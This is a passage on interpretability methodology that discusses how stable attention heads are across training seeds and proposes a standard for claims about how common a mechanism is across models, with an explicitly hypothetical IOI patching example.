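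In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models in 26 configurations, changing only the random seed between runs of the same configuration. They trained 50 models for each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and five for each configuration with GPT-2 small's 12-layer design.

They measured each head's stability by finding the head in the same layer of each other run with the most similar attention pattern, then averaging these similarities. In one eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. In the models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was typically 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The S-Inhibition heads of GPT-2 small lie in this range, so a researcher should not expect to find them under the same numbers, or perhaps with the same attention patterns, in a retrained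 model.

Training with AdamW, an optimiser that limits the growth of the weights, also made heads more stable in the deeper models, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. So an estimate of how common a mechanism is in models trained one way may not apply to models trained another way.

The residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads were. This suggests that claims about information in the residual stream may carry over to new models more easily than claims about particular heads. However, Bali and colleagues used different similarity measures for the stream and the heads, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. They also did not test whether any particular circuit recurred, and similar attention patterns don't prove that two heads do the same job.

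The number of runs limits how precisely a study can estimate a mechanism's prevalence. If the mechanism appeared in five of five runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its prevalence would be 57% to 100%. If it appeared in 50 of 50, the interval would be 93% to 100%.

### A standard for prevalence claims

A paper that says how common a mechanism is should meet these conditions:

1. It defines the population, including the model, the kind of text and any prompts it leaves out.
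2. It gives the rule for sampling from that population, and reports how many cases it excluded and why.
3. It sets the test for success on a single prompt or model before looking at the results.
4. It measures success on new prompts, preferably from new templates, after choosing the layer, span or heads.
5. It gives an interval that treats the template, passage or training run as the unit wherever results within one are likely to be similar.

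The replication by Kadu and colleagues meets much of this standard. They registered the heads, the analysis and the limits in advance, used templates they had not tried before, and summarised the results by template. They make no claim about a population from their larger analysis of 185 runs, because the runs share prompts and tasks.

For an IOI patch, a claim that meets the standard might read, with invented numbers: "In GPT-2 small, we sampled 50 passages, each from a different document, in which one of two names is repeated. Patching the last token after layer 8 restored at least 0.8 of the logit difference in 46 of them (92%, 95% interval 81% to 97%)." This claim covers only one model, and generalizing it to language models would also require a sample of models.
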